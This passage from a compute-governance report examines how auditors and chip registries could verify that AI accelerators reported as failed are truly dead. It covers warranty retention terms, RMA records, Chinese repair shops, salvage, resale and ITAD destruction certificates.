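A careful owner could stay within those limits. An owner with 10,000 covered GPUs in 1,250 servers would have a cap of 500. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite from Illinois, about 45 GPUs would fail each year, or 225 in five years. The owner could keep almost all of them and still have room under the cap for others that hadn't failed, although the extra requests might attract Dell's attention.

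NVIDIA's terms are less clear. Its *Media Retention Services* (2023) offers owners of DGX A100 and H100 servers one option for solid-state drives and a comprehensive one for defective media in "all components within the covered system". The comprehensive option appears to include GPUs, but the datasheet doesn't name them. An earlier program, described in the *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* (2018), explicitly let customers who upgraded a DGX-1 keep the old "GPU sled", the assembly holding its previous GPUs. *Value Add Support Services* from NVIDIA still lists the comprehensive option, for DGX systems and networking switches.

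The stated reason for these services is that a returned part's memory might hold sensitive data. That argument is weaker for an unplugged GPU, whose memory is empty, than for a drive.

When a customer keeps the GPU, the vendor never receives or tests it. The vendor's file contains the claim, some evidence from the owner and a record of the replacement shipment. These records are enough to settle the warranty claim, but not to remove the old GPU from the owner's ledger. Dell's contract requires customers to retain physical control of the parts they keep, so an auditor can reasonably ask to see them.

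### Two serial numbers for one failure

Suppose module A fails and the vendor sends module B. If the registry lists only servers, it doesn't record the swap. If it lists modules, it shows that A was removed and B was added, but not that B replaced A.

An auditor could probably match the serial numbers by hand for one server. In a fleet of 10,000 GPUs with 45 replacements a year, 45 new serial numbers replace 45 old ones, and the total would stay at 10,000 even if five of the old modules had never reached the vendor.

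Matching by date doesn't always work either. NVIDIA sells DGX customers spare parts to keep on site, and the customers manage those spares themselves. When module A fails, a customer might replace it with module B, which has been on a shelf for a year, and then shelve module C when it arrives from the vendor. A replacement can also be faulty. Exxact describes a case in which a GPU failed and then a replacement card did, so one position in a server could hold three cards with different serial numbers in a short time.

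NVIDIA's DGX terms let it repair or replace a faulty product, using new or refurbished parts, or give a refund if it can do neither. Module B might therefore be a repaired module that another company reported as failed last year. If it kept its old serial number, the registry would show a chip in use that had been reported as failed. If a repair shop moved the GPU package to a different board, the same die might now run under a number that never appeared in the first owner's usage log.

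The seemingly simple remedy is one shared entry for each return:

- the old module's serial number and, if someone recorded it earlier, the die's fused identifier
- the RMA number, with the dates of shipment and receipt
- the vendor's test result and what it did with the old module
- the serial number of the replacement

NVIDIA's support guide describes case numbers and return tracking but no public record that links the old serial number to the new one. Vendors presumably keep some link internally. Dell, for example, continues support on the replacement but not on the GPU that the customer keeps, so it needs to be able to tell the two apart.

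A return can also include more than the failed part. NVIDIA decides whether to approve the return of a component or the whole product. If an eight-GPU server goes back because of one bad module, seven working GPUs go with it, and the owner needs to record that all eight have left. Exxact counts more than 800 tickets in which a full system went to a repair depot, though not all of those systems would have held eight GPUs.

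### Returns through a server maker or reseller

A DGX customer can deal with NVIDIA directly. Many other customers have NVIDIA GPUs in servers from companies such as Dell, HPE or Lenovo. Under NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support* (2025), NVIDIA helps these customers diagnose a faulty GPU, but they must arrange the replacement through the server maker. Public guidance on the details is limited. In *Support process for GPU failure in HGX system*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, ugurbas, the owner of an eight-GPU HGX system, asked whether to ship a failed GPU back or expect a technician and was told to open a case.

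Under this arrangement, NVIDIA may have the record of the diagnosis and the server maker the record of the return, under different case numbers. Dell identifies parts by its PPID, while NVIDIA's tools report the module's serial number, so an auditor would need a table matching the two. A reseller such as Exxact can add another company to the chain, and many of Exxact's successful cases depended on ASUS, Supermicro or another manufacturer handling the part. Its cleanest tickets can end with a replacement delivered or a credit, among other outcomes, but neither of those two shows what happened to the old GPU.

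A direct return is easier to trace because one company, or its agent, approves the claim, supplies the replacement and receives the old part. An indirect return is harder to fake because the owner would have to deceive more companies, and their records might contradict each other. But an auditor would need all of those companies to cooperate, and the last one to hold the chip, which has the most important record, may have no contract with the owner.

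Under NVIDIA's 2025 support terms, customers also review their inventory with an NVIDIA account manager every year, and NVIDIA may inspect the site or request more documents. This is close to an outside stock count, but its purpose is to charge for support on every eligible product, so it focuses on quantities and new purchases and has no procedure for failed chips. It seems feasible to add the serial numbers of failed and returned chips to the review.

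### Warranty accounts

NVIDIA's financial reports show how much it sets aside for warranty claims and how much of that it uses. The annual figures below come from NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), and the half-year figures from a quarterly filing by NVIDIA (2026).

| Period | Opening balance ($ million) | Added | Used | Closing balance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Year to 28 January 2024 | 82 | 278 | 54 | 306 |
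| Year to 26 January 2025 | 306 | 1,203 | 219 | 1,290 |
| Year to 25 January 2026 | 1,290 | 2,474 | 957 | 2,807 |
| Six months to 26 July 2026 | 2,807 | 720 | 589 | 2,938 |

The additions are estimates of what returns and warranty claims will cost, and most of them relate to the business segment that includes data-center products. The amount used is closer to a measure of actual claims. It more than quadrupled in the year to January 2026, while revenue rose by about 65%. More failures could explain the difference, but so could more machines under warranty or more expensive parts, and the warranty note gives no unit counts.

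NVIDIA publishes neither the number of claims nor the cost per claim, so estimating the number of chips from the $957 million requires guessing what a claim costs. At $30,000 each, the money would cover about 32,000 claims, and at $10,000 it would cover about 96,000. Many of the claims may not involve an AI accelerator, because the segment behind most of the additions also sells networking and automotive products.

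Even an accurate average wouldn't show whether a particular chip had died. Thirty false claims at $30,000 each would add $900,000 to a table that NVIDIA rounds to the nearest million. A chip that dies after its warranty expires never enters the account. If a customer keeps a supposedly failed GPU, the replacement costs NVIDIA the same whether the old one is dead or still running elsewhere.

No vendor appears to publish how many accelerators customers return, how many pass its tests, how many it repairs or scraps, or their serial numbers. Vendors must have some of these figures, since Dell couldn't enforce its clause on unusual failure rates without knowing the usual ones. An auditor could check one claimed failure without the totals if the vendor confirmed whether the module with that serial number arrived, when, under which RMA number, and what happened to it afterwards. Until vendors answer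 such requests, an auditor could ask the owner to log in to NVIDIA's support portal, where customers can track their returns, and compare the entries with the owner's own file.

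## Repair, salvage and resale of failed accelerators

An operator whose GPUs are under warranty has little reason to find out which part of a failed module is broken. Lenovo's service manual *The H100/H200 GPU Model components* has trained technicians replace large assemblies, such as a GPU with its heat sink or an entire baseboard. If a capacitor worth a few cents has burned out, the technician still removes the whole module, and the owner can truthfully record a failed GPU. Another company may find the module worth repairing, and the chip then returns to service after its owner has reported it as failed.

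### The Shenzhen repair shops

The best public evidence of such repairs comes from China. NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips there, so their owners use other repair firms. Reuters described these firms in a July 2025 story, which BNN Bloomberg ran as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. Reuters interviewed two repair firms in Shenzhen and spoke to chip traders and others in the industry. The sources declined to be named, although buying, selling and repairing these GPUs is legal in China.

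According to the two firms, about a dozen companies offered such repairs. Both worked mainly on H100s, along with A100s and other chips. One had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a new company for the AI work. The new company repairs up to 500 chips a month and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. Its social media advertising shows a room with space for 256 servers, where it tests repaired GPUs under conditions like those in a customer's data center. The other firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It says it can repair up to 200 a month, and it charges about 10% of a GPU's original selling price.

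Reuters didn't estimate how many chips the whole trade repairs. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* based its headline number on applying the larger firm's figure of 500 a month to the other firms. At that rate, twelve firms would repair 72,000 chips a year, but the only other firm with a known figure claims less than half that rate. Together the two firms claim at most 8,400 repairs a year, and both have an incentive to overstate their volume.

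Even a reliable count of repairs would be of little use for estimating how many chips are in China. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate from Illinois, 8,400 failures would imply a fleet of almost 1.9 million GPUs. But Reuters's industry sources said that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. That repair rate of 20–50% a year would imply a fleet of 17,000 to 42,000. Part of the gap arises because a shop counts replacing a fan as a repair, while the Illinois rate covers only GPU replacements.

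The origin of the chips is also uncertain. The United States banned exports of the H100 to China before the chip launched, so the H100s in these shops probably got around the ban. The A100 had been on the market for more than two years before it was banned, so some A100s could have arrived legally. The BNN Bloomberg story describes GPUs in China that had run around the clock for years, so many of the repairs may be for local owners who get their chips back. The story gives no example of a chip that an owner abroad had written off as dead.

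Later in 2025, the hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus released a documentary for which its crew spent three weeks in Asia filming smugglers, middlemen and repairers, as it describes in *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market*. In ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China*, Gamers Nexus editor Steve Burke describes a repair shop that had no deliberate part in smuggling but fixed whatever customers brought in, including export-controlled GPUs, and so kept them in circulation. NVIDIA had told Reuters that running restricted products without its approved support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". The shops' business is evidence against that claim, although nobody has published how often their repairs succeed or how long they last.

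### Repairable and fatal faults

Burke told ChinaTalk that the silicon in a video card rarely fails. The failed part is usually a capacitor or a MOSFET, a transistor that switches power, and a replacement costs about three cents. He was speaking of video cards in general, and the proportions may differ for data-center modules. Many of the failures in Titan's GPUs also came from the circuit board, though, in their case from resistors.

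Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* sorts accelerator faults by whether a workshop could fix them. Parts of its list are informed guesses based on the services Reuters described. The table follows that list and adds each repair's probable effect on a chip's identifiers.

| Fault | Repair | Effect on identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Dried thermal paste or a broken fan | Replace it | None |
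| Failed capacitor or transistor in the power circuit | Solder in a new one | None |
| Damaged or oxidized connector pins | Clean or replace them | None |
| Cracked solder joints under the package | Reheat or replace the solder | None if the package returns to the same board |
| Circuit board damaged beyond repair | Move the package to another board | Different label serial number, same fused identifier |
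| Worn memory | Switch to spare rows or a spare channel | Attestation may fail after a fuse repair |
| Interposer coming apart | None | Electronic reading unlikely |
| Cracked die | None | Electronic reading unlikely |

According to Tom's Hardware, cracks in the die are relatively rare, as is damage to the interposer, the layer inside the package that connects the die to its memory. If that is right, most modules that operators pull from servers still contain a die that could work again.

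Memory repair is the most doubtful case. *Datacenter GPU Repair*, an advertisement from a Japanese workshop, offers to replace individual HBM stacks on H100s and H200s, as well as power parts and cracked solder, with a turnaround of one to two weeks and a 90-day warranty. Replacing an HBM stack is harder than replacing a power transistor, which is ordinary electronics work, because the stack sits inside the same package as the die, on connections far finer than the solder balls underneath. The advertisement gives no success rate. A registry can't safely assume that a chip with ruined memory is permanently out of use, but the claim that HBM stacks can be replaced needs better evidence than an advertisement.

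The workshop also X-rays boards to find fractures. An owner who wants a registry to accept that a chip is permanently dead could supply similar evidence, such as an image of a cracked die, because a failed field diagnostic shows only that the module doesn't work now. The owner would still have to show that the image is of the right chip, which may take a laboratory if the die no longer responds.

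### Salvage and mixed identities

A workshop can also build one working unit from parts of several failed ones. Gamers Nexus met repairers who built their own high-end cards with parts from NVIDIA's defective products. Burke also told ChinaTalk about an accelerator at a university that appeared to have been assembled from spares or parts of defective units. He suspected that some parts come from factories, where a defective accelerator goes into a bin and it is unclear what happens to it next. A registry that starts with finished chips would not have listed those parts.

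Most evidence of large-scale salvage concerns gaming cards. In Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, a factory manager describes dismantling more than 4,000 cards in one month so that their GPUs could go into AI hardware. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* covers a video of production lines that move the GPU and memory of a newer card onto a board made to fit servers. These cards worked before they were dismantled, and a gaming card's memory chips sit separately on the board, so the process is easier than with a data-center module. The cases do show that factories can transplant GPUs by the thousand. Tom's Hardware's *China repurposes used Nvidia GPUs* cites a Digitimes report that firms also strip down second-hand A100 and H100 cards and rebuild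 them into systems for running AI models, but it gives no details of how far they take the cards apart.

Suppose three owners each report a dead module. Module A has a cracked die on a good board. Module B has a good die on a burned board. Module C has a cracked die and a ruined board, but its power transistors still work. A repairer moves B's package onto A's board and replaces a weak transistor with one from C. The repaired module works, and it has A's label and B's die.

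All three reports were honest, yet one chip is running again. An inspector who scans the label would conclude that A is working again and might accuse its owner of lying. An inspector who reads the fused identifier would correctly identify the chip as B, if someone recorded B's identifier before it failed. The software serial number may not show which chip is running, because it belongs to the board.

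The leftover parts cause a second problem. The repairer still has A's cracked die and B's burned board, which still carries B's label. Put together, they look like a dead module B. B's owner could buy that module and present it to an auditor while B's die runs elsewhere. The auditor would find the right label on hardware that is dead.

The supply of good boards limits how many chips salvage can restore. Suppose that of 100 failed modules, 60 have a good die on a bad board, 20 have a bad die on a good board, and 20 have nothing usable. Swapping parts among them yields 20 working modules. A factory that could make new boards, as the gaming-card factories do, could restore 60. No public reporting shows anyone making replacement boards for H100 modules in quantity, but if someone did, a registry that closes an entry when the circuit board fails would miss the restored chips.

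### Refurbishment and the used market

Chips that have been repaired, or that never stopped working, can be resold through several channels. Vendors refurbish returned parts and, as NVIDIA's DGX terms allow, send them out as warranty replacements. Independent companies do similar work as part of IT asset disposition (ITAD), the trade that collects, wipes, resells, recycles or destroys retired computer equipment. *Used GPUs for AI*, a market guide by Philpot, the marketing director of the computing company Luxor Technology, distinguishes "used" GPUs, which buyers take as they are, from "refurbished" ones, which a reseller has tested and may cover with a warranty. According to the guide, refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more. This premium is an incentive to buy hardware of doubtful condition cheaply and get it through a test.

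Working chips sell for enough to make many repairs worthwhile. Barkr, a firm that values loan collateral, puts used H100s at $25,000 to $30,000 and A100s at $10,000 to $15,000 in *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026). Its index of resale prices (July 2024 = 100) reached a record 118.2 in March 2026. Philpot gives a wider range for A100s, about $7,800 to $18,900, and puts a used server with eight H100s at $150,000 to $180,000, which works out to $18,750 to $22,500 per GPU.

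These figures are rough. Barkr combines public listings with its own transaction data, but most published prices are asking prices, and IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) warns that such material can't support conclusions about the whole market. For example, an eBay seller asked $59.7 million in October 2026 for 300 decommissioned racks with 9,600 A100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. That is about $6,200 per GPU, with 4,200 server processors included, well below Barkr's range.

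Theory also conflicts with Barkr's index. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that each new generation of chips, arriving every 12 to 18 months, lowers the price buyers will pay for old ones. That is probably right in the long run, but demand for old chips was large in 2026. A marketplace for used and refurbished GPUs opened that July, with requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of units, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

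In China, scarcity has raised prices further. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*, found that a server with eight B300 GPUs cost about 7 million yuan in April, up from about 4 million in late 2025. The same server cost roughly $550,000 in the United States. Their sources blamed a crackdown on smuggling, including a prosecution in March. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million by November. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled to as much as $82,000.

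Whether a module is "beyond economic repair" depends on these prices. In 2025 an H100 sold for $45,000 to $53,000 on Chinese black-market sites, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*. If a repair attempt cost $2,800 whether or not it worked, the owner of a broken H100 would profit on average if more than about one in 16 attempts succeeded. A broken A100 left unrepaired in 2025 might have been worth repairing after prices tripled, if the owner had kept it. A registry that accepts an owner's judgment that repair isn't worthwhile is therefore recording a judgment based on that year's prices.

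### Getting a repaired chip back into the registry

A repaired chip should reappear in the registry under its original identifier, with its new holder and a record of the repair. A vendor could make these entries for the modules it refurbishes, because it has the original manufacturing records. An independent refurbisher could read the identifiers during testing and report them, if a registry required it.

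Outside those channels, nothing ensures that anyone reports the repair. A workshop that gives a 90-day warranty has to recognize its own work, so it probably records an identifying number for each module, but it has no duty to share those records, and its customers may not want it to. Pan and colleagues found that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding NVIDIA hardware directly on their books, for fear of US sanctions. NVIDIA does not service or support diverted systems, so their owners would not lose warranty coverage by staying out of a registry.

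Bulk sales make individual chips even harder to track. Barkr's early data suggest that eight-GPU servers sell about four times as fast as individual cards. A server's sale papers may list only the chassis number, so a buyer could receive a repaired module that the registry still lists as dead under a previous owner's name.

A failed chip should stay in the registry until someone verifies that its die no longer exists, much as the draft treaty requires. Anyone who registers a module should have to supply its fused identifier as well as its label, and the registry should reject a "new" chip whose die it already lists. These measures would work on a repaired chip only if its new owner registers it or an inspector finds it.

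If an inspector finds a supposedly failed chip in use, the first owner can plausibly say that it sold a broken module for parts and a stranger repaired it. But the owner might equally have sold a working module and invented the failure. A dated test result and the buyer's confirmation that the module arrived broken would support the owner's account, though the owner and buyer could collude to fake both. An owner can avoid the dispute by having the dies destroyed before selling failed modules for parts.

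## Destruction standards and what a certificate proves

An owner who wants a failed module destroyed usually hires an IT asset disposition (ITAD) company, which sends back a certificate of destruction. Many of these companies are certified under published standards, which mostly protect customers from data leaks and the public from toxic waste. The standards are therefore designed for customers who want their hardware destroyed. An auditor checking a claim of destruction can't assume the customer wanted that, because the customer may be hiding something.

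### From loading dock to smelter

First, the owner and the contractor agree on what is leaving the building. ADISA's *ICT Asset Recovery Standard 8.0* (2026), a UK standard for ITAD companies, bases the level of detail on how sensitive the customer's data is. At the lowest of its three levels, the two sides count boxes, pallets or containers. At the middle level, they count items by type, such as 20 PCs. They list each item by serial number or another unique identifier only at the highest level. At every level, the person releasing the load, the carrier and the employee who receives it sign and date the paperwork.

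The load then travels in a locked vehicle. i-SIGMA's *Certification Specifications Reference Manual* (2026), the rulebook for the NAID AAA data-destruction certification, requires lockable cabs and fully enclosed, lockable cargo boxes. For ADISA's most sensitive customers, an ITAD company that uses an outside carrier must send its own staff along unless the customer has approved the carrier in writing.

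After the hardware arrives, the contractor logs each item in its own system. Unless the contract sets another deadline, ADISA allows 72 hours for this at the lowest level and 24 hours at the middle one. The contractor may therefore make the first list of serial numbers days after the hardware left the owner. If a pallet went out with 39 modules instead of 40, the pallet count would still match and the contractor's list would contain 39 numbers. Even if the owner had its own list of 40, nobody could tell which side had lost the module.

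Sorting is the next step, in which contractors following ADISA's rules remove asset tags and any other mark that could identify the previous owner, including marks etched into the casing. This protects the customer if the contractor resells the machine, but it removes evidence linking the hardware to the owner's records. An auditor would want photographs taken before this step.

R2v3 is a certification for electronics recyclers run by the nonprofit Sustainable Electronics Recycling International (SERI). SERI's *Data Destruction/Sanitization Methods and Processing* explains that a recycler may destroy a machine's hard drive and sell the rest of the machine after testing it and disclosing the missing part. The owner of a server could therefore receive a certificate for eight shredded drives while the server's eight GPUs went to another data center. Nobody would have broken a rule, but an auditor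 who thought the certificate covered the whole server would remove eight working accelerators from the registry.

The remaining hardware goes through a shredder. Recyclers separate the fragments by material and sell the metals to smelters, normally by weight. From then on, the paperwork describes tons of scrap rather than individual modules.

### What the standards are meant to prevent

Many ITAD companies refer to guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) describes three ways to remove stored data. Clearing prevents recovery with simple tools. Purging prevents recovery in a laboratory but may leave the device usable. Destroying the device also prevents laboratory recovery and leaves the device unable to store data. NIST issued the final version in September 2025, after a July draft, to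 replace its 2014 guidelines.

All three definitions concern data, not whether the hardware can still compute. Unplugging a GPU empties its memory, which removes most of the data these guidelines are meant to protect. A contractor could therefore fulfill the guidelines' purpose and still have a GPU that can train a model.

NIST doesn't certify ITAD companies. i-SIGMA complains that service providers can misuse the NIST 800-88 guidelines and clients can misapply them. i-SIGMA has an interest in the argument because it runs its own certification, but the complaint is reasonable. A certificate that mentions NIST 800-88 shows only that the contractor claims to have followed the guidelines.

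Certification adds outside audits. NAID AAA is mainly about data security and covers more than 950 locations, according to i-SIGMA's *Why Become Certified?* R2v3 combines data security with rules on how recyclers handle waste. Its rival e-Stewards, which the environmental group Basel Action Network set up, focuses on keeping toxic electronic waste out of poorer countries. ADISA built its standard around UK data protection law.

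| Standard | Records of items | Video | Subcontractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAID AAA | Receipt by type and quantity; serial numbers for hard drives | Access points and all processing, kept 90 days | Customer gets the name, the service and a warning if uncertified |
| R2v3 | Device tracking at facilities with the data sanitization certification | Required for physical destruction at those facilities | Certified, or verified by the recycler |
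| ADISA 8.0 | Boxes, item types or serial numbers, depending on level | Entrances, unloading and processing areas, kept at least a week | Customer must agree in the contract |

SERI's *Difference between "Core 7-Data Security" vs. "Appendix B-Data Sanitization" requirements* explains that a facility with only the basic R2v3 certification may destroy devices under NIST's methods and check that the method worked. Tracking and video are mandatory only under the stricter Appendix B, so an R2v3 certificate alone doesn't guarantee that a recycler films its shredding.

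When a recycler subcontracts destruction, its records can also end before the material is destroyed. R2v3 allows a recycler to stop tracking material at the first certified company that receives it, according to SERI's *Highlights Sheet 2021* (2021). Suppose company A collects 400 failed modules and sends them to certified company B, which uses a shredding plant run by company C. A's records can end with the shipment to B, so an auditor would have to ask B what happened to the modules.

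### Whether a GPU gets its own entry

Much depends on whether a contractor regards a GPU as a device that holds data. R2v3's definition of data, which SERI quotes in its guidance, includes "licensed or proprietary information" on an electronic device or memory component. Read literally, this might cover the firmware stored on a GPU module. But a recycler could just as easily treat an unplugged GPU as an ordinary circuit board. Chandramouli and Hibbard count both volatile and permanent memory as storage media, but advise most organizations to focus on permanent memory.

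NAID AAA's rules for hard drives cover the serial numbers of every drive or device that a contractor destroys for each customer. For a general handover, the receipt has to give only the type and quantity of material, so "400 GPU modules" would be enough. i-SIGMA has a separate endorsement for destroying products, and a GPU that holds no data would fit best under that one. An owner who wants serial numbers on the paperwork should require them in the contract, whichever endorsement the contractor holds.

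ADISA's highest level comes close to what an auditor needs. Contractors must track every item from collection, and their final reports must include each device's serial number, make and model. But the "device" could be a whole server, and ADISA's example of a typical specification lists the CPU, memory and storage but no GPU. A failed module that arrives separately would probably get its own entry, while the same module inside a retired server might not.

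None of these rules clearly requires a contractor to record a GPU module by its own number wherever it is found, and none calls for the identifier fused into the die. Even ADISA's "unique identifier" can be a barcode sticker the contractor applies at pickup. A sticker is enough to track a box through a warehouse, but someone has to link it to the manufacturer's serial number before it can help with a missing usage log.

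Large cloud operators keep their own inventories. Google's public security documentation describes tracking data-center equipment by barcode and asset tag from acquisition to destruction, and crushing or shredding drives that staff can't erase. An operator with such a system could easily tag and record each GPU module. But the record would still be the operator's own, and the destruction procedure Google describes is for drives.

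### How auditors check the contractors

The audits for these certifications mainly check whether a company has sound procedures and follows them. A NAID AAA auditor examines personnel files, vehicles, locks, alarms and written policies. Employees with access to customers' material need criminal background checks, repeated every three years. ADISA's highest level adds random staff searches with electronic wands or body scanners. These measures make it harder for an employee to walk out with a GPU.

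Direct checks of the destruction are more limited. NAID AAA requires 90 days of video, clear enough to identify people and what they are doing, but the auditor watches only four two-minute samples, or eight minutes out of about 130,000. The samples can show that the cameras work and the recordings exist, but an auditor is very unlikely to see a substitution.

Under R2v3, auditors trace shipments through documents. SERI's *R2 Guidance & Knowledge Base* suggests identifying each shipment by an invoice, packing-list or bill-of-lading number and matching it to other papers. This can show that a pallet arrived and left again, but a pallet with one module missing would pass the same test. SERI warns in the license terms of its *R2v3 Documents Library* that "every audit affords only a sampling" and that compliance with a standard can't guarantee a result.

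An auditor checking whether modules were destroyed could ask for the video, but much of it might already have been deleted. If the auditor visited once a year and the contractor shredded modules at a steady rate, 90 days of recordings would cover about a quarter of that year's destruction. ADISA's minimum of one week would cover about 2%. Longer storage is cheap, so an owner could require it by contract, at least for recordings of the shredder.

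Contractors can also be tempted to sell modules without the owner's knowledge instead of destroying them. At Barkr's prices for used H100s, 40 modules that turned out to work would be worth at least $1 million. Background checks and cameras address that risk, but they do much less when the contractor and owner agree on a false story, because the owner is the customer and would normally be the one to complain.

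### Reading the certificate

The July 2025 draft of NIST's guidelines lists what a full certificate should contain for each item. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, lists most of the same fields in its summary of the final version. The table applies these fields to a GPU module.

| Field | What it records | Weakness for a claimed death |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer and model | The product | Thousands of modules match |
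| Serial number | Usually the number on a label | The label may sit on a board whose die is elsewhere |
| Owner's property number | The owner's asset tag | The tag may belong to the server |
| Source | The computer or user it came from | One server position may have held several modules |
| Method and technique | For example, destruction by shredding | Gives no proof of what entered the shredder |
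| Tool | The equipment or software | Two shredders can leave very different fragments |
| Verification method | How somebody checked the result | Fragments may look alike whichever module they came from |
| Destination | Where the remains went, if known | A smelter's records are normally by weight |
| Name, position, date, place and signature | Who checked the work | The signer may work for the contractor or the owner |

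The serial number deserves the closest look because the contractor can copy it from the owner's list, scan it from the label, or read it electronically from the device. Copying adds no evidence, since it only repeats what the owner wrote. The NIST draft gives the example of a worker scanning barcodes for the model and serial number while sanitizing each item. BitRaser's *What is a Certificate of Destruction?* describes the same practice under the final version. A scan shows that the label was in front of the scanner, but the label might already have been off the module.

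Reading serial numbers electronically gives better evidence but only works if the device responds. Oracle, which sells servers and runs a cloud service, publishes a sample certificate from its erasure tool. The certificate gives the server's chassis number and the type, model and serial number of each component the tool erased. The run took 2 minutes and 21 seconds. A similar tool could list the GPU modules in a working server just before its owner retires it, but not a GPU that had already stopped responding. The sample also certifies only that the components were erased, and they may still work.

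SERI's *R2v3 Formal Interpretation 1.0 Data Sanitization Software* (2022) similarly requires erasure software to record the result for each unique identifier. Physical destruction has no equivalent automatic record because a shredder can't identify the module inside it.

Other certificates give only a count or a weight. For example, a certificate for 400 modules weighing 2 kilograms each might state that the contractor shredded 800 kilograms of circuit boards. An owner who kept five modules could add 10 kilograms of old network cards, and the weight would still match. A count of 400 would be slightly harder to fake, because the owner would need five objects that looked like GPU modules, such as broken modules from the scrap trade.

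Some batches may lack per-item certificates because Chandramouli and Hibbard let organizations skip them for large numbers of items that hold data of very low sensitivity. Dead GPUs could fall into this category, even though each one may be worth more than a rack of hard drives.

The person who signs the certificate may also not be independent of the owner. The draft asks for details of the individuals who verified and validated the work, but its list has no field for an outside witness. If an organization destroys its own equipment, its employee may sign the certificate, which then adds no independent evidence that the chip was destroyed.

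A certificate from an outside contractor is stronger evidence than an in-house one. It shows that a named company made a specific, dated statement, and the company may have to pay if the statement is false. ADISA requires contractors to carry insurance against claims arising from failures in their service. A contractor also risks losing its certification and its customers. These risks give most contractors good reason to be careful, but some ITAD companies have issued false certificates.

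But the contractor owes its duty to the customer. An honest owner can sue a contractor that carelessly loses its modules, but an owner that never sent the modules, or sent different ones, has no reason to challenge the certificate and benefits from filing it. To be useful in verification, the certificate would also have to be addressed to the auditor or the registry, with a penalty that either could enforce.

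Certificates also can't show what the owner left out. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if an organization doesn't track its storage media from the day they arrive, certificates show which items it sanitized but not whether it sanitized all of them. An owner with 50 missing GPUs and 45 perfect certificates looks fully compliant until someone compares the certificates with a ledger.

### What the shredder leaves

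How well a later inspector can check the certificate against the scrap depends on the size of the fragments. An H100's die has an area of 814 square millimeters and is a little under 3 centimeters across. The US National Security Agency limits fragments of solid-state drives to 2 millimeters. At that size the die would become about 200 pieces, and 400 modules would leave roughly 80,000 pieces of processor silicon mixed with fragments of memory, copper and circuit board.

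If five of the 400 modules had never been in the batch, about 1,000 of those 80,000 pieces would be missing, and nobody could tell by looking at the scrap. Sampling and chemical analysis might show that the batch contained GPU modules, but not that it contained all 400 or which ones they were. Most of the printed labels would also be shredded.

Coarser shredders, such as those made for hard drives, can produce pieces several centimeters long, so a large part of a die, or conceivably a whole one, could come through intact. ADISA raises the same concern about flash memory and tells operators to check the hopper and the fragments for intact memory. An intact GPU die might be worth recovering, although the shredder would very probably crack it.

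The standards require small pieces because a fragment of a storage chip can still contain readable data. Chandramouli and Hibbard go further and advise against shredding or pulverizing for all but the least sensitive data, because storage is now so dense. They also warn that a hole through a drive may leave the rest readable.

A processor is different because one crack through the die is normally enough to permanently disable it. Someone who wants to stop a GPU from computing could drill or crush the die and keep the pieces together. This would be less thorough than a 2-millimeter shred, but it would leave far more evidence for a laboratory to examine, so very fine shredding can be a disadvantage for an auditor.

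### Witnessed destruction

Shredding at the customer's site often happens inside a truck, where the customer can't see it. At the middle level of ADISA's rules for this work, a camera films the items going into the machine. At the highest level, the contractor can link each item to its destruction, because workers agree a list of identifiers with the customer, then scan or photograph each item before shredding it. Video is acceptable if it is clear enough to read the drive's serial number.

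The same procedure would work for GPU modules if a worker also took off the heat sink and showed the package to the camera. With the heat sink still on, the camera could film the right label on a module whose package somebody had already removed.

Other industries have rules that are closer to what a chip registry needs, because they are meant to stop hardware from being reused. US aviation regulations list mutilation as one way to keep a part with a limited service life from flying again after it has worn out. The damage must leave the part beyond repair and impossible to rework so that it looks airworthy. The second condition matters for accelerators too, because a good board and its label can give another die a false identity. A registry that adopted the aviation rule would require ruining both the die and the board.

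When the US military demilitarizes surplus weapons and equipment, it asks one person to certify the destruction and a second to verify it, each with a signature. For accelerators, the second signature should come from someone paid by neither the owner nor the contractor, because a witness the owner hires has much the same conflict of interest as the contractor.

A workable procedure could use most of what ITAD companies already do. The contractor would list each module by serial number at pickup and hold the batch until an auditor had chosen and examined a sample. ADISA normally expects contractors to sanitize data-carrying equipment within 5 to 45 working days of collection, depending on the level, but customers can agree in writing to a longer wait. After the examination, a worker would photograph each label and exposed package, break the die in front of the witness, ruin the board, and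 seal the pieces in a numbered bag. The bags would go to the smelter once the auditor had no more questions.

This would cost more than tipping a pallet into a shredder. At 15 minutes per module, 400 modules would take one person 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. That labor would cost little compared with 400 new accelerators, though owners would also have to pay for the witness and the storage.

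A witness can confirm that a die with a particular label above or beside it is now in pieces. Showing that this die produced the missing usage log requires either an identifier that someone read before the failure or evidence that a laboratory can still find in the silicon.

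## Laboratory methods for identifying a dead chip

A laboratory can identify a module, or the die on it, from a printed label, a number in the board's memory, a number fused into the die, a secret key, or small physical differences left by manufacturing. These are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to fake. Those that are harder to fake also tend to require more of the chip to be working, so the best evidence is often unavailable for a dead chip.

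### Labels and board memory

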